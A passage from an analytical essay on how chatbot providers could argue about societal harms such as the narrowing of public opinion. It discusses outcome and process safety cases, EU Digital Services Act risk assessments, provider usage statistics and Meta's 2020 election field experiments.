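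The manual also distinguishes a safety case for a continuing service from one for a change to that service. A case for a change normally covers only the risks that the change creates or alters, and it assumes or shows that the earlier situation was tolerable. The airspace case was for a change, and a joint AI case could be too. It would cover only what chatbots add to existing influences on opinion, and would not have to argue that the country's opinions were varied enough before chatbots.

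A joint safety case is system-level only if someone can act across the whole system when its argument fails. In Europe, supervisors could suspend the 1,000-foot rule after reports of turbulence and return to a separation of at least 2,000 feet, and aircraft without approval had to stay out of the airspace. A joint AI case would be system-level in the same sense if the authorities could lower the 8-point limit for every provider and exclude any that exceeded it. If the integrator could only collect and publish figures, its work might support each provider's own safety case, but nobody would be responsible for the system as a whole.

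## What could a provider claim about its effect on society?

Without an authority to run a joint safety case, each provider can make claims only about its own service. It can make an outcome-bounding claim that its chatbot reduces the variety of opinion by no more than a stated amount, or a process-adequacy claim that it looks for the harm and responds to it well enough, without stating a limit on the harm.

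Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes, and that it isn't enough for a developer to show that it met a design standard or used the best available tests. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) seem more permissive in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They reviewed 112 studies, and their list of argument types includes a "guideline-based" argument, in which a developer argues that a risk is acceptable because the developer followed a recognised process.

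The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a guideline-based argument also includes a premise about outcomes. Its first premise is that the system follows a certain safety framework, and its second is that no system following the framework poses an unacceptable risk. Buhl and colleagues also allow arguments from guidelines, as long as the developer explains why following them keeps the risk acceptable. They adapted the idea from European railway rules, and railways have long accident records that people can check a guideline against.

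Nobody could support the second premise for homogenisation, because there is no record of what happened to a country's opinions after its chatbot providers followed a given process. An honest provider would have to drop that premise and claim only that its process is adequate. By Buhl and colleagues' definition, the result wouldn't be a safety case. It might still be useful, but the provider should give it another name, because readers of a "safety case" will assume that someone has argued the harm is small.

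### When regulators settle for process

Regulators sometimes accept process claims anyway, and Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when this makes sense. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, a regulator can tell them what equipment to use. If it can measure results cheaply, it can set a limit and let companies decide how to meet it. If neither condition holds, it can use management-based regulation, which requires companies to find their own hazards, plan how to control them and follow the plan.

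One of their examples is American food safety. Government inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Plants also differ too much for one set of equipment rules. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore told meat and poultry plants to identify every step at which they could control contamination. For each step, a plant has to set a limit, monitor whether it is met and correct any breach.

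Chatbots meet both conditions fairly well. Changes in a country's opinions are hard to measure. There are few large providers, but Coglianese and Lazer also count an industry as varied if its technology keeps changing, as chatbot technology does. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the theory to AI. They argue that management-based regulation may often be the only practical option for ill-defined or hidden harms, and that it can push companies to define such harms more clearly.

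But the theory also relies on companies knowing more about their hazards than the regulator does. A meat processor knows which of its machines are hard to clean, whereas a chatbot provider knows what its chatbot answered but not what users went on to think. There is therefore less reason to trust the provider's process than a meat processor's.

### An outcome case

The top-level claim of an outcome case for homogenisation might be that, in the year after release, the chatbot will reduce the variance of adults' opinions on 20 named public questions by no more than 2%, compared with a year in which its users had no chatbot. Variance is the average squared distance between people's opinions and the average opinion, so it falls as opinions move closer together. The 2% limit is invented, and somebody would have to justify it.

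The table breaks the claim into sub-claims. Each has evidence that could support it and a defeater, meaning a reason that, if true, would undermine the sub-claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most 30% of adults use the chatbot for questions like these | Usage records and a public survey | Other companies' apps run on the same model, so more people see its answers |
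| The chatbot moves users' opinions towards the national average by at most 2% of the distance | An experiment in which a random group goes without it | The people who went without it used a rival chatbot |
| Users' opinions have the same average and the same variance as everyone else's | A public survey | Users lean to one side |
| The chatbot has no effect on people who don't use it | A comparison of towns with many users and towns with few | Many teachers and journalists use it |
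| The 20 questions are a fair sample of public debate | The reasoning of the outside panel that chose them | Opinions narrow on a question that nobody listed |

If these sub-claims are true, a short calculation gives the loss. Let p be the share of people whose opinions the chatbot affects, and let k be the fraction of the distance to the average that they move. On a scale from 0 to 100 with an average of 50, someone at 80 moves to 79.4 if k is 0.02. Each affected person's distance from the average shrinks to (1 − k) times what it was, and the squared distance to (1 − k)² times. The variance among these people therefore falls by 1 − (1 − k)², which equals 2k − k². Since only a share p of the population is affected:

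loss of variance = p(2k − k²)

With p = 0.3 and k = 0.02, the loss is 0.3 × 0.0396, or 1.2%, which meets the 2% limit. With k = 0.04, the loss is 2.4%, which exceeds it. The provider should use the upper limit of the plausible range for k, not its best estimate. If its best estimate is 0.02 but it can't rule out 0.04, it hasn't supported the claim.

The gap between passing and failing is very small for an individual. At k = 0.04, the person at 80 moves to 78.8 instead of 79.4, a difference that only a large experiment could detect.

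### How the calculation can go wrong

The simplest problem is spillover, since people who never use the chatbot still talk to people who do. If this moves non-users a fraction s of the way towards the average, the loss grows by (1 − p)(2s − s²). Suppose non-users move a quarter as far as users, so s is 0.005. This adds 0.7 percentage points and brings the loss to 1.9%, just inside the limit. If they move half as far, the loss is 2.6% and the claim fails. A weak effect on non-users matters because they outnumber users by more than two to one.

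The chatbot may also pull people towards a point away from the average. This makes little difference to the variance if users are typical of the population, but it can make a large difference if they aren't. Take a question on which opinions average 50, with a standard deviation of 20. The 30% of people who use the chatbot average 64, the rest average 44, and opinions vary equally within the two groups. The chatbot moves every user 2% of the way towards some point on the scale:

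| Point towards which users move | Change in the population's variance |
|---|---|
| 100 | +0.6% |
| 50 | −1.5% |
| 0 | −3.5% |

The formula gives a fall of 1.2% in all three cases. Users become more like one another whether they move towards 100 or towards 0. Moving towards 100 also makes them less like everyone else, and this second effect is larger, whereas moving towards 0 makes them more like everyone else. A provider that knew p and k exactly could still be wrong about whether it had met the limit, or even whether variance had risen or fallen.

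Variance is also an imperfect measure of variety, because it is highest when half the population is at 0 and half is at 100, which leaves only two opinions. A chatbot could meet the limit by splitting people into hostile camps, so the provider would need a second measure, such as the effective number of views. The change in variance also depends on the period measured. If users moved 2% of the remaining distance to the average every year, the variance would fall by 5.5% in five years.

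An outcome claim risks false precision. Suppose the evidence allows any value of k from 0.01 to 0.04, and non-users may move between zero and half as far as users. The loss could then be anywhere from 0.6% to 5.1%, even if the formula is otherwise right. A provider that reported 1.2% would be choosing one figure from that range. It could also try several combinations of questions and measures until one passed, unless a regulator had fixed them in advance.

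Still, the big advantage of an outcome claim is that critics can show it to be wrong. They can dispute the value of k or produce evidence of spillover, and everyone can see how the answer changes.

### A process case

The top-level claim of a process case for the same harm might be that the provider has an adequate process for finding and reducing any narrowing of opinion its chatbot causes.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
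|---|---|---|
| The provider tests how varied each new version's answers are | Dated test reports | The test measures variety in wording and misses a loss of variety in ideas |
| It surveys a panel of users twice a year | Survey data that outsiders can inspect | The panel is too small to reveal a 2% pull |
| A named executive must respond to a bad result within 90 days | Records of past decisions | No bad result has ever delayed a release |
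| Independent auditors review the process every year | Audit reports | The auditors check that the tests took place, but not whether they work |

A provider could start collecting this evidence now, because nearly all of it comes from the provider's own activities. But the defeaters are realistic. For example, a test of wording would have missed the narrowing of ideas in college application essays.

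The more serious weakness is that all four sub-claims could be true even if the range of opinions in the country narrowed. The company would then have what Haddon-Cave, writing after the Nimrod accident, called "paper safety".

In food safety, the paperwork itself often falls short. Coglianese and Lazer report that the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations of the planning rules in 44. Of those 44 plants, 42 hadn't fully analysed their hazards. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors about once a year. In about half of the visits, the production line the inspectors had chosen wasn't running, so they could only read the records.

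Even so, Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10–60%, depending on the product, after the new rules began. Coglianese and Lazer caution that this before-and-after comparison doesn't control for other causes. But the department at least knew that Salmonella had fallen, because it tested the meat. If a chatbot provider had a process case but no one measured public opinion, no one would know whether the process was helping.

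Companies may also have reasons not to study their own effects too closely. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm with a 10% chance of finding a $1 million saving if it studies its own operations, which makes the study worth up to $100,000 to the firm. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will find a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will make the firm carry it out at a cost of $2 million. The firm would then lose $100,000 on average by doing the study, even if the study were free, so it won't do it. A provider that expects to have to fix any homogenisation it discovers is in a similar position. A regulator would therefore have to require providers to look for homogenisation as well as fix it.

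Planning alone can work when it serves the company's interests. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state expects companies to find changes that make economic sense for them. A chatbot provider would have no comparable incentive if users preferred a short, confident answer over a survey of opinions.

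Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help, but that their results are unlikely to be "significant or reliable enough" to make them society's main approach to environmental protection. According to a report for ACUS (2024), a US agency that advises other agencies on procedure, risk regulation handles predictable, easily quantified harms better than unknown ones. This is a problem for process-adequacy claims, because a provider would make one when it couldn't quantify the harm.

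Coglianese and Crum want audits because companies may otherwise produce the required plans only as a formality. Besides checking that the tests took place, an auditor could test the provider's analysts. For example, the auditor could give them ordinary survey data mixed with data from an invented population whose opinions grow more alike, and see whether they notice the trend. If they don't, the process is inadequate, even if the records are complete.

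### Comparison with an earlier version

A provider can also make claims that fall between the two forms, such as that a new version of its chatbot is no worse than the last. Lee and colleagues recommend such comparisons when nobody can measure safety directly. The provider can put the same questions to both versions and compare how varied the answers are, without knowing how either version affects the country.

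A worked example from Lee and colleagues shows how much depends on the measure. In a government pilot, an AI model replaced one of the two people who score each bid for a contract. In a trial on 200 synthetic bids, the average inconsistency was 2.8% between a person and the AI, and 3.0% between two people. Lee and colleagues treat this as support for the claim that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one, which is much broader than the evidence. Reviewers who share blind spots will also agree, but they are less likely to catch each other's mistakes, which is part of the reason for having a second reviewer. In a safety case about homogenisation, more agreement could itself be the harm.

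Small declines can also add up if each version is compared only with the previous one, so the provider should compare every version with the same fixed reference. Comparing answers still doesn't account for the number of users. If the share of adults using the chatbot rose from 30% to 60% and k stayed at 0.02, the loss of variance would double from 1.2% to 2.4%, even though the chatbot was no worse.

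Lee and colleagues found that published safety cases often rely on a comparison with an older system without saying whether anyone had shown that system to be safe. Nobody has shown that older chatbots are safe in their effect on public opinion.

### A limit on one design choice

A provider could instead promise something specific about its product. Lee and colleagues describe claims that a system is safe because its design restricts what it can do, such as connecting to outside databases. A chatbot provider could claim that, on the 20 named questions, its chatbot always describes at least three widely held positions before favouring any of them.

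Whether a model's answers follow a rule is much easier to test than the model's effect on society. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers all follow the rule, the provider can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 answers in 1,000 break it, as long as the sample reflects real conversations.

Coglianese and Crum think fixed rules can work alongside a company's own risk management where the problem is well specified. They suggest that a regulator might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves. The purpose of that rule is obvious, but it is less certain that hearing three positions keeps opinions varied, because users might all adopt whichever position comes first. By Buhl and colleagues' standard, the provider would still need evidence connecting its claim about the product to an outcome.

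### A commitment to act

A provider could also say in advance what evidence would make it change its approach. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers track indicators after release and specify which events would require them to update the safety case. But Lee and colleagues found that no more than 10% of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring during use and to decisions based on that monitoring.

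Suppose a provider promises to restore the previous version of its chatbot if its users' opinions lose 1% of their variance relative to other people's. The trigger has to be well below the level the provider wants to avoid, because measuring and responding take time. If a survey takes three months to report and the provider needs another month to act, a loss growing by 0.2 percentage points a month will have reached 1.8% by the time the old version returns, and one growing by 0.3 points a month will have reached 2.2%. Restoring the old version might also fail to restore people's opinions, just as antibiotic resistance persisted after farmers stopped using the drugs in poultry.

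The choice of indicator matters as much as the threshold. The Department of Agriculture had combined its planning rules with limits on Salmonella, which gave it some of the benefits of both forms of claim. But in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had exceeded its authority, partly because the limits counted contamination that was already on the raw meat when it reached the plant. A survey of a chatbot's users has the same problem, since rival chatbots, schools or the news may have narrowed their opinions.

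A provider could deal with this through two indicators with different consequences. If its chatbot's answers became less varied than a fixed reference, it would have to change the chatbot, because nobody else could be responsible. If its users' opinions became less varied, it would have to pay for an independent investigation of the cause and publish the findings, whether or not its product was found to be a cause.

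## What have providers claimed so far?

The closest thing in force to a provider's safety case for harms to society is the risk assessment that EU law requires of the largest online services. The Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must also do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

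The risks to assess under the Act include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, on people's physical and mental well-being, and on fundamental rights, among them media freedom and pluralism. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks. Homogenisation would fit under civic discourse or media pluralism, although the Act doesn't mention it. The erosion of a court or welfare office would probably have to be covered under fundamental rights. Neither article specifies how large a negative effect is tolerable, so each company has to decide what counts as a low risk.

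### How Google assessed its search engine

Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) covers the year to June 2025. Google says it had no regulatory guidance on method and devised its own. It wrote 42 "risk statements", each describing a possible harm, and estimated the inherent risk of each harm, meaning its severity and probability if Google did nothing to prevent it. It then reviewed its safeguards and estimated the residual risk.

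Google's method can account for population-level harms. Severity counts for more than probability, and it depends partly on how many people a harm would affect, including people who don't use the service, and partly on whether anyone could reverse it. But Google calls its estimate of inherent risk "theoretical and high-level", and it rates the residual risk from Search to media pluralism and civic discourse only as "low". Because this outcome claim has no number, it is hard to say what evidence would refute it.

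Google supports the claim with studies by outsiders. Researchers at Stanford spent six months collecting first-page results for every candidate for US federal office in 2018 and found that Search excluded neither left-wing nor right-wing sources. Researchers in Hamburg compared the top ten results from four search engines for 3,537 queries and found that Google's results came from the widest range of websites. Google also cites The Economist, which found no ideological bias in Google's news results.

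These are real measurements, and Google didn't make them itself, but they describe search results, not what people went on to think. The number of websites is also a poor guide to the number of viewpoints. If ten newspapers print the same agency story, a page that links to all ten gives readers only one account of events.

A bigger problem is that the studies date from 2019 to 2022, before Google introduced AI Overviews to EU users in 2025. This feature puts an AI-written summary above the links, so someone who used to choose among ten websites may now read one answer. Studies of the old results page cannot show that the new one is equally varied. Google describes how it tested the feature and screens out hateful, explicit and inaccurate content, but none of those safeguards addresses the possibility that millions of people will read much the same summary.

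Microsoft has reached a similar conclusion about its search engine, Bing, which also has generative AI features. In its second and third yearly assessments, Microsoft rated the residual risk to civic discourse and elections as "Low".

### What an audit can establish

Each company must also pay for a yearly independent audit. Microsoft publishes Bing's risk assessment, the auditor's report and, where the auditor has recommended changes, its response to them.

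The auditor's opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative, is about whether the company complied with the Act. A company could comply by assessing its risks diligently and taking sensible measures, even if the public's opinions kept becoming less varied. The audit therefore supports a claim that the company's process was adequate better than it supports a claim about outcomes. To support the rating of "low", an auditor would need a definition of "low" and some measurement of the public to compare with it.

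Companies also check their own work. Google's internal compliance function confirmed that the company's safeguards were "reasonable, proportionate, and effective". That wording comes from the law and doesn't show how much any safeguard achieved.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission decided that ChatGPT's search function has enough users in the EU for the Digital Services Act to treat ChatGPT as a very large search engine. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under the Act's strictest rules. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, more than four times the threshold for designation.

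The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, so OpenAI's first risk assessment isn't due yet. The public may wait much longer to read it. Microsoft began its yearly assessments of Bing in August 2023, but the first set of companies' reports wasn't published until November 2024. With the same delay, OpenAI's report would appear in about April 2028, and by then the company will probably have replaced the models it assessed. A company may publish sooner, as Google did with its 2025 report.

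It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment has to cover. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays a Politico report that the designation does not cover most conversations. The Act should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for.

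Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI's assessment could cover conversations, because OpenAI has to assess its search engine's "related systems" and the chat function could qualify as one. They add that how OpenAI designs and trains its model also affects the search answers, so even a narrow assessment would have to examine the model.

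How this is resolved matters a great deal for assessing homogenisation. In the experiments on biased writing assistants, people's opinions changed without any web search. An assessment limited to search could show that ChatGPT cites a wide range of sources, but it would leave out the conversations in which ChatGPT helps people form a view.

AI developers usually test their models in laboratory conditions. The lawyer Tobias Mast argues in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026) that the assessment should also consider how people in the EU actually use the service. He thinks the Act could complement the EU's AI Act in this way, with one law addressing the model and the other the service built on it.

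### Rates of troubling conversations

AI companies have voluntarily published some figures about actual use. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*, from October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though these groups may overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in how they are detected can alter the figures considerably.

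These rates of distress among users don't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress, relieved it or made no difference. They could rise because the chatbot was harming people, or because more people in distress had started turning to it for help, even if most of them felt better afterwards.

The same month, in *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, OpenAI described a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to politically charged. An AI grader looked for five faults:

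- giving political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side
- amplifying the user's slant
- dismissing the user's view
- declining to answer without good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias.

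This figure looks small partly because it is a share of all responses, and most people's requests have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, a rate of 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. A more basic limitation is that the figure measures bias rather than homogenisation. A chatbot could give every user the same balanced summary of a debate and score perfectly for bias, while drawing everyone towards the same way of framing the issue.

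Anthropic has come closer to measuring an effect on people's judgement. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated tool to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could reduce a user's control over their beliefs, values or actions. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's belief that strangers are persecuting them, tell them whether their partner is a bad person, or write a message to their partner that they send unchanged.

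| Severe potential to distort | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 conversations |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 conversations |

For a service with 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would amount to about 77,000 daily. Users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, so a provider that trained its chatbot to please them might make the problem worse. But the researchers measured only the potential for disempowerment, because they had the conversations and mostly could not see what people did or believed afterwards.

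All three studies estimate how often something happens in conversations. To get from there to an effect on people, a provider would need a second quantity:

effect = people exposed × (average outcome with the service − average outcome without it)

The companies have published estimates related to the first factor. Estimating the second requires a counterfactual, which can't be established from conversation records alone. The formula also works only for harms that add up across individuals, such as distress, so it doesn't cover a loss of variety in a country's opinions.

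### When does persuasion become a severe risk?

AI companies also have safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

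OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and said it would deal with the problem through other means, such as rules on political campaigning. European policy is closer to Google's approach. Hacker and colleagues note that the code of practice for the AI Act lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

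Google's wording covers scale but would probably miss homogenisation. In the earlier example of an outcome case, a pull that moved a person from 80 to 78.8 on a 100-point scale was enough to break the provider's limit. Few people would call this a substantial change of belief, and it might come from ordinary questions outside any high-stakes context.

### Are the reports for show?

Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) criticises the published risk assessments. The two organisations, which campaign for civil liberties and democracy, read the reports for Google Search and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and X. They found long lists of safeguards but no baselines, counterfactual analysis or measurable outcomes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards worked. They warn that the reports could become a "compliance ritual".

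The campaigners also rated each company on four benchmarks, using a scale from very weak to very strong. Of the 20 ratings, 12 were "weak", seven were "limited" and one, for the evidence that Meta's safeguards work, was "very weak". The ratings are the campaigners' judgements, but Google's section on media pluralism supports their main complaint, because it includes no measure of how varied users' exposure is and no comparison with a different design.

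Another of their criticisms, which matters even more for homogenisation, is that the companies mostly attribute risks to "bad actors", such as foreign governments that spread disinformation, and treat their own designs as neutral tools that others misuse. Homogenisation can happen without a bad actor, so a company that looks only for misuse could investigate thoroughly and still miss it.

Legal scholars have made a similar charge against the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues describe a concern about "risk theatre", where the Act's duties give the appearance of strong safety governance while nobody has settled which risks count. Regulators are partly at fault. The EU's board of national digital regulators published a review of the first reports, but Liberties and EPD point out that the board expressly declined to give guidance or judge whether companies had complied.

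The defence of publishing such claims is that other people can then test them. *Making systemic risk assessments work* describes the Act as creating a "virtuous loop", but acknowledges that assessments of this kind are new to companies, academics and regulators. On this view, the early reports will be poor, but criticism from outsiders will improve the later ones.

The record so far gives the loop limited support. Liberties and EPD compared the reports published in late 2025 with those from a year earlier and found little substantive progress. But the Act also lets the Commission demand internal documents. According to EUbusiness, it did so for Bing in 2024 because it suspected that Microsoft had not dealt adequately with risks from generative AI, such as invented facts and deepfakes. The request was legally binding and covered documents that Bing had left out of an earlier reply.

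Independent researchers can request data too, if regulators approve them. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews are taking readers away from news sites. If they are, Google will find it harder to defend its "low" rating for media pluralism. OpenAI will come under the same rules in January 2027.

The defence is therefore partly convincing, provided that companies disclose information that later researchers can use. A rating of "low" gives them little to check. OpenAI's first assessment would be more useful if it recorded how varied ChatGPT's answers are on a fixed list of public questions, along with the prompts, the model version and the number of people who ask about each subject. OpenAI can collect this information now at modest cost, but nobody outside the company will be able to collect it once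 OpenAI has retired the model.

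## Can field experiments with providers supply the evidence?

A provider's records show what its chatbot told people, but not what those people would have thought without it. Researchers can study this with a randomised field experiment, in which they change a service for a randomly chosen group of its real users and compare them with the rest. No chatbot provider seems to have published a large experiment of this kind on political opinion. Meta and outside academics ran large experiments on social media during the 2020 US presidential election and published the results.

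### Who controlled the 2020 study

Meta's researchers approached two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led a team with 15 other academics. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes the terms of the collaboration. The academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not suppress a result. They also registered their analysis plans before the data were available, which made it harder to search for a convenient finding afterwards.

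Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, the project's official observer, Michael Wagner, explains that only Meta's staff held the raw data on individual users, while the academics checked the code and watched some of the analysis on a shared screen.

### What the trials found

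In a three-month trial, the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks for each user, with one that showed the newest posts first. In Facebook feeds, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% and uncivil content fell by 43%. People spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. But NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports no significant change in their political knowledge, polarisation or other key attitudes.

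A second trial removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. People knew less about the news as a result but were no less polarised.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. The experiment, on 23,377 Facebook users, reduced the share of posts that came from like-minded friends, pages and groups to 36.2% in the treatment group, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Politically neutral sources filled more of the gap than opposing ones did. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party).

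The most drastic trial took people off the platforms. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of the users $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the others $25 to stay off for one week. People who left Facebook participated less in politics, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer petitions online. They knew less about recent news, though they may also have been less likely to believe false stories. The effects on polarisation and on trust in the election were close to zero.

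The project also included a trial on political advertising, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from some participants' feeds for six weeks and detected no effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*).

### How small is "no effect"?

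Researchers usually express such effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. Nyhan and colleagues were confident that none of their eight effects was as large as 0.12 SD in either direction. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. An effect just under 0.12 SD would equal more than five years of that growth, and the trial could not rule out an effect of that size for at least one attitude. For most attitudes, the estimated effect was within 0.03 SD of zero.

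The deactivation trial was more precise. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.062. The result was not significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they tested. But if the estimate is right, five weeks without Facebook undid about a year and a half of growth in polarisation, which is not obviously negligible.

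An outcome-bounding claim with a limit of 0.05 SD would fail on the Facebook result because the interval extends to 0.062 SD, even though the researchers fairly describe the effect as close to zero.

### Independence by permission

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner, who watched more than 500 hours of meetings, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for future partnerships.

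One reason was that Meta limited the experiments the academics could run. Some wanted to invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation. Meta did not agree, so they tested options such as a chronological feed. In a safety case, a provider may have to show that no practicable redesign would reduce a harm. It can't show that if it has refused to test the redesigns that outsiders thought most promising.

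The academics also depended on Meta to tell them what was possible. Wagner told Hendrix about one team that asked for data on who follows whom and was refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

Meta's researchers also suggested finishing the experiments first, and they had told Wagner that they expected these papers to show the smallest effects. Experiments are quicker to analyse, which would be an innocent reason for that order, but the first headlines were mostly favourable to Meta. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the results added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that the academics disagreed with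 the company's spin, and Wagner pointed out that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause of polarisation.

### The control group's feed changed

The trial of the chronological feed is also disputed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes altered the control group's feed partway through the trial, and Guess and colleagues did not report them.

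Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. In the trial, people with the algorithmic feed saw 40.9% less untrustworthy content than people with the chronological feed. Part of that gap may therefore have come from temporary measures that Meta later withdrew.

The emergency period covered a little over half of the trial. If Meta's changes caused the whole 24% fall and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 32% instead of 41%, and the usual algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than that feed. This rough calculation is only an illustration, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

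Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a reasonable caveat about applying the findings elsewhere, but readers couldn't learn from it that the comparison changed during the experiment. The effect on attitudes is harder to judge. If the emergency measures also made the ordinary feed less divisive, the trial would have understated how much the algorithm normally polarises people.

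The deactivation trial is less exposed to this criticism because it ended on election day, when the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began. Its effect on polarisation was also small.

Chatbot providers would have the same problem, since they often update their models. A provider running a three-month trial would have to freeze the control group's version or publish a dated log of every change. Otherwise nobody could tell what the new version had been compared with.

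### Experiments without the company's help

Researchers can sometimes change what people see without asking the platform. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign and had them install a browser extension. Each time someone opened their feed, the extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model checked them for hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. The server then reordered the feed and returned it, with a delay of about three seconds.

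The extension pushed hostile posts far down one group's feeds for a week, so people in that group saw 91% fewer of them than their control group. Their feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. In a separate experiment, the feelings of people who saw 23% more hostile posts cooled by 2.5 degrees. The researchers calculate that these shifts equal about three years of change in American polarisation. Three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so few were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

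The estimates are imprecise. The interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be trivial. But even an enormous trial can miss an effect if it changes the wrong thing, and this trial was much better targeted than the Meta trials because it changed the posts that the researchers suspected of causing harm instead of a whole category of sources.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used an existing setting on X that lets people choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed. In 2023 they assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other, which let them test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. According to a passage quoted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, switching it on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.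 It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

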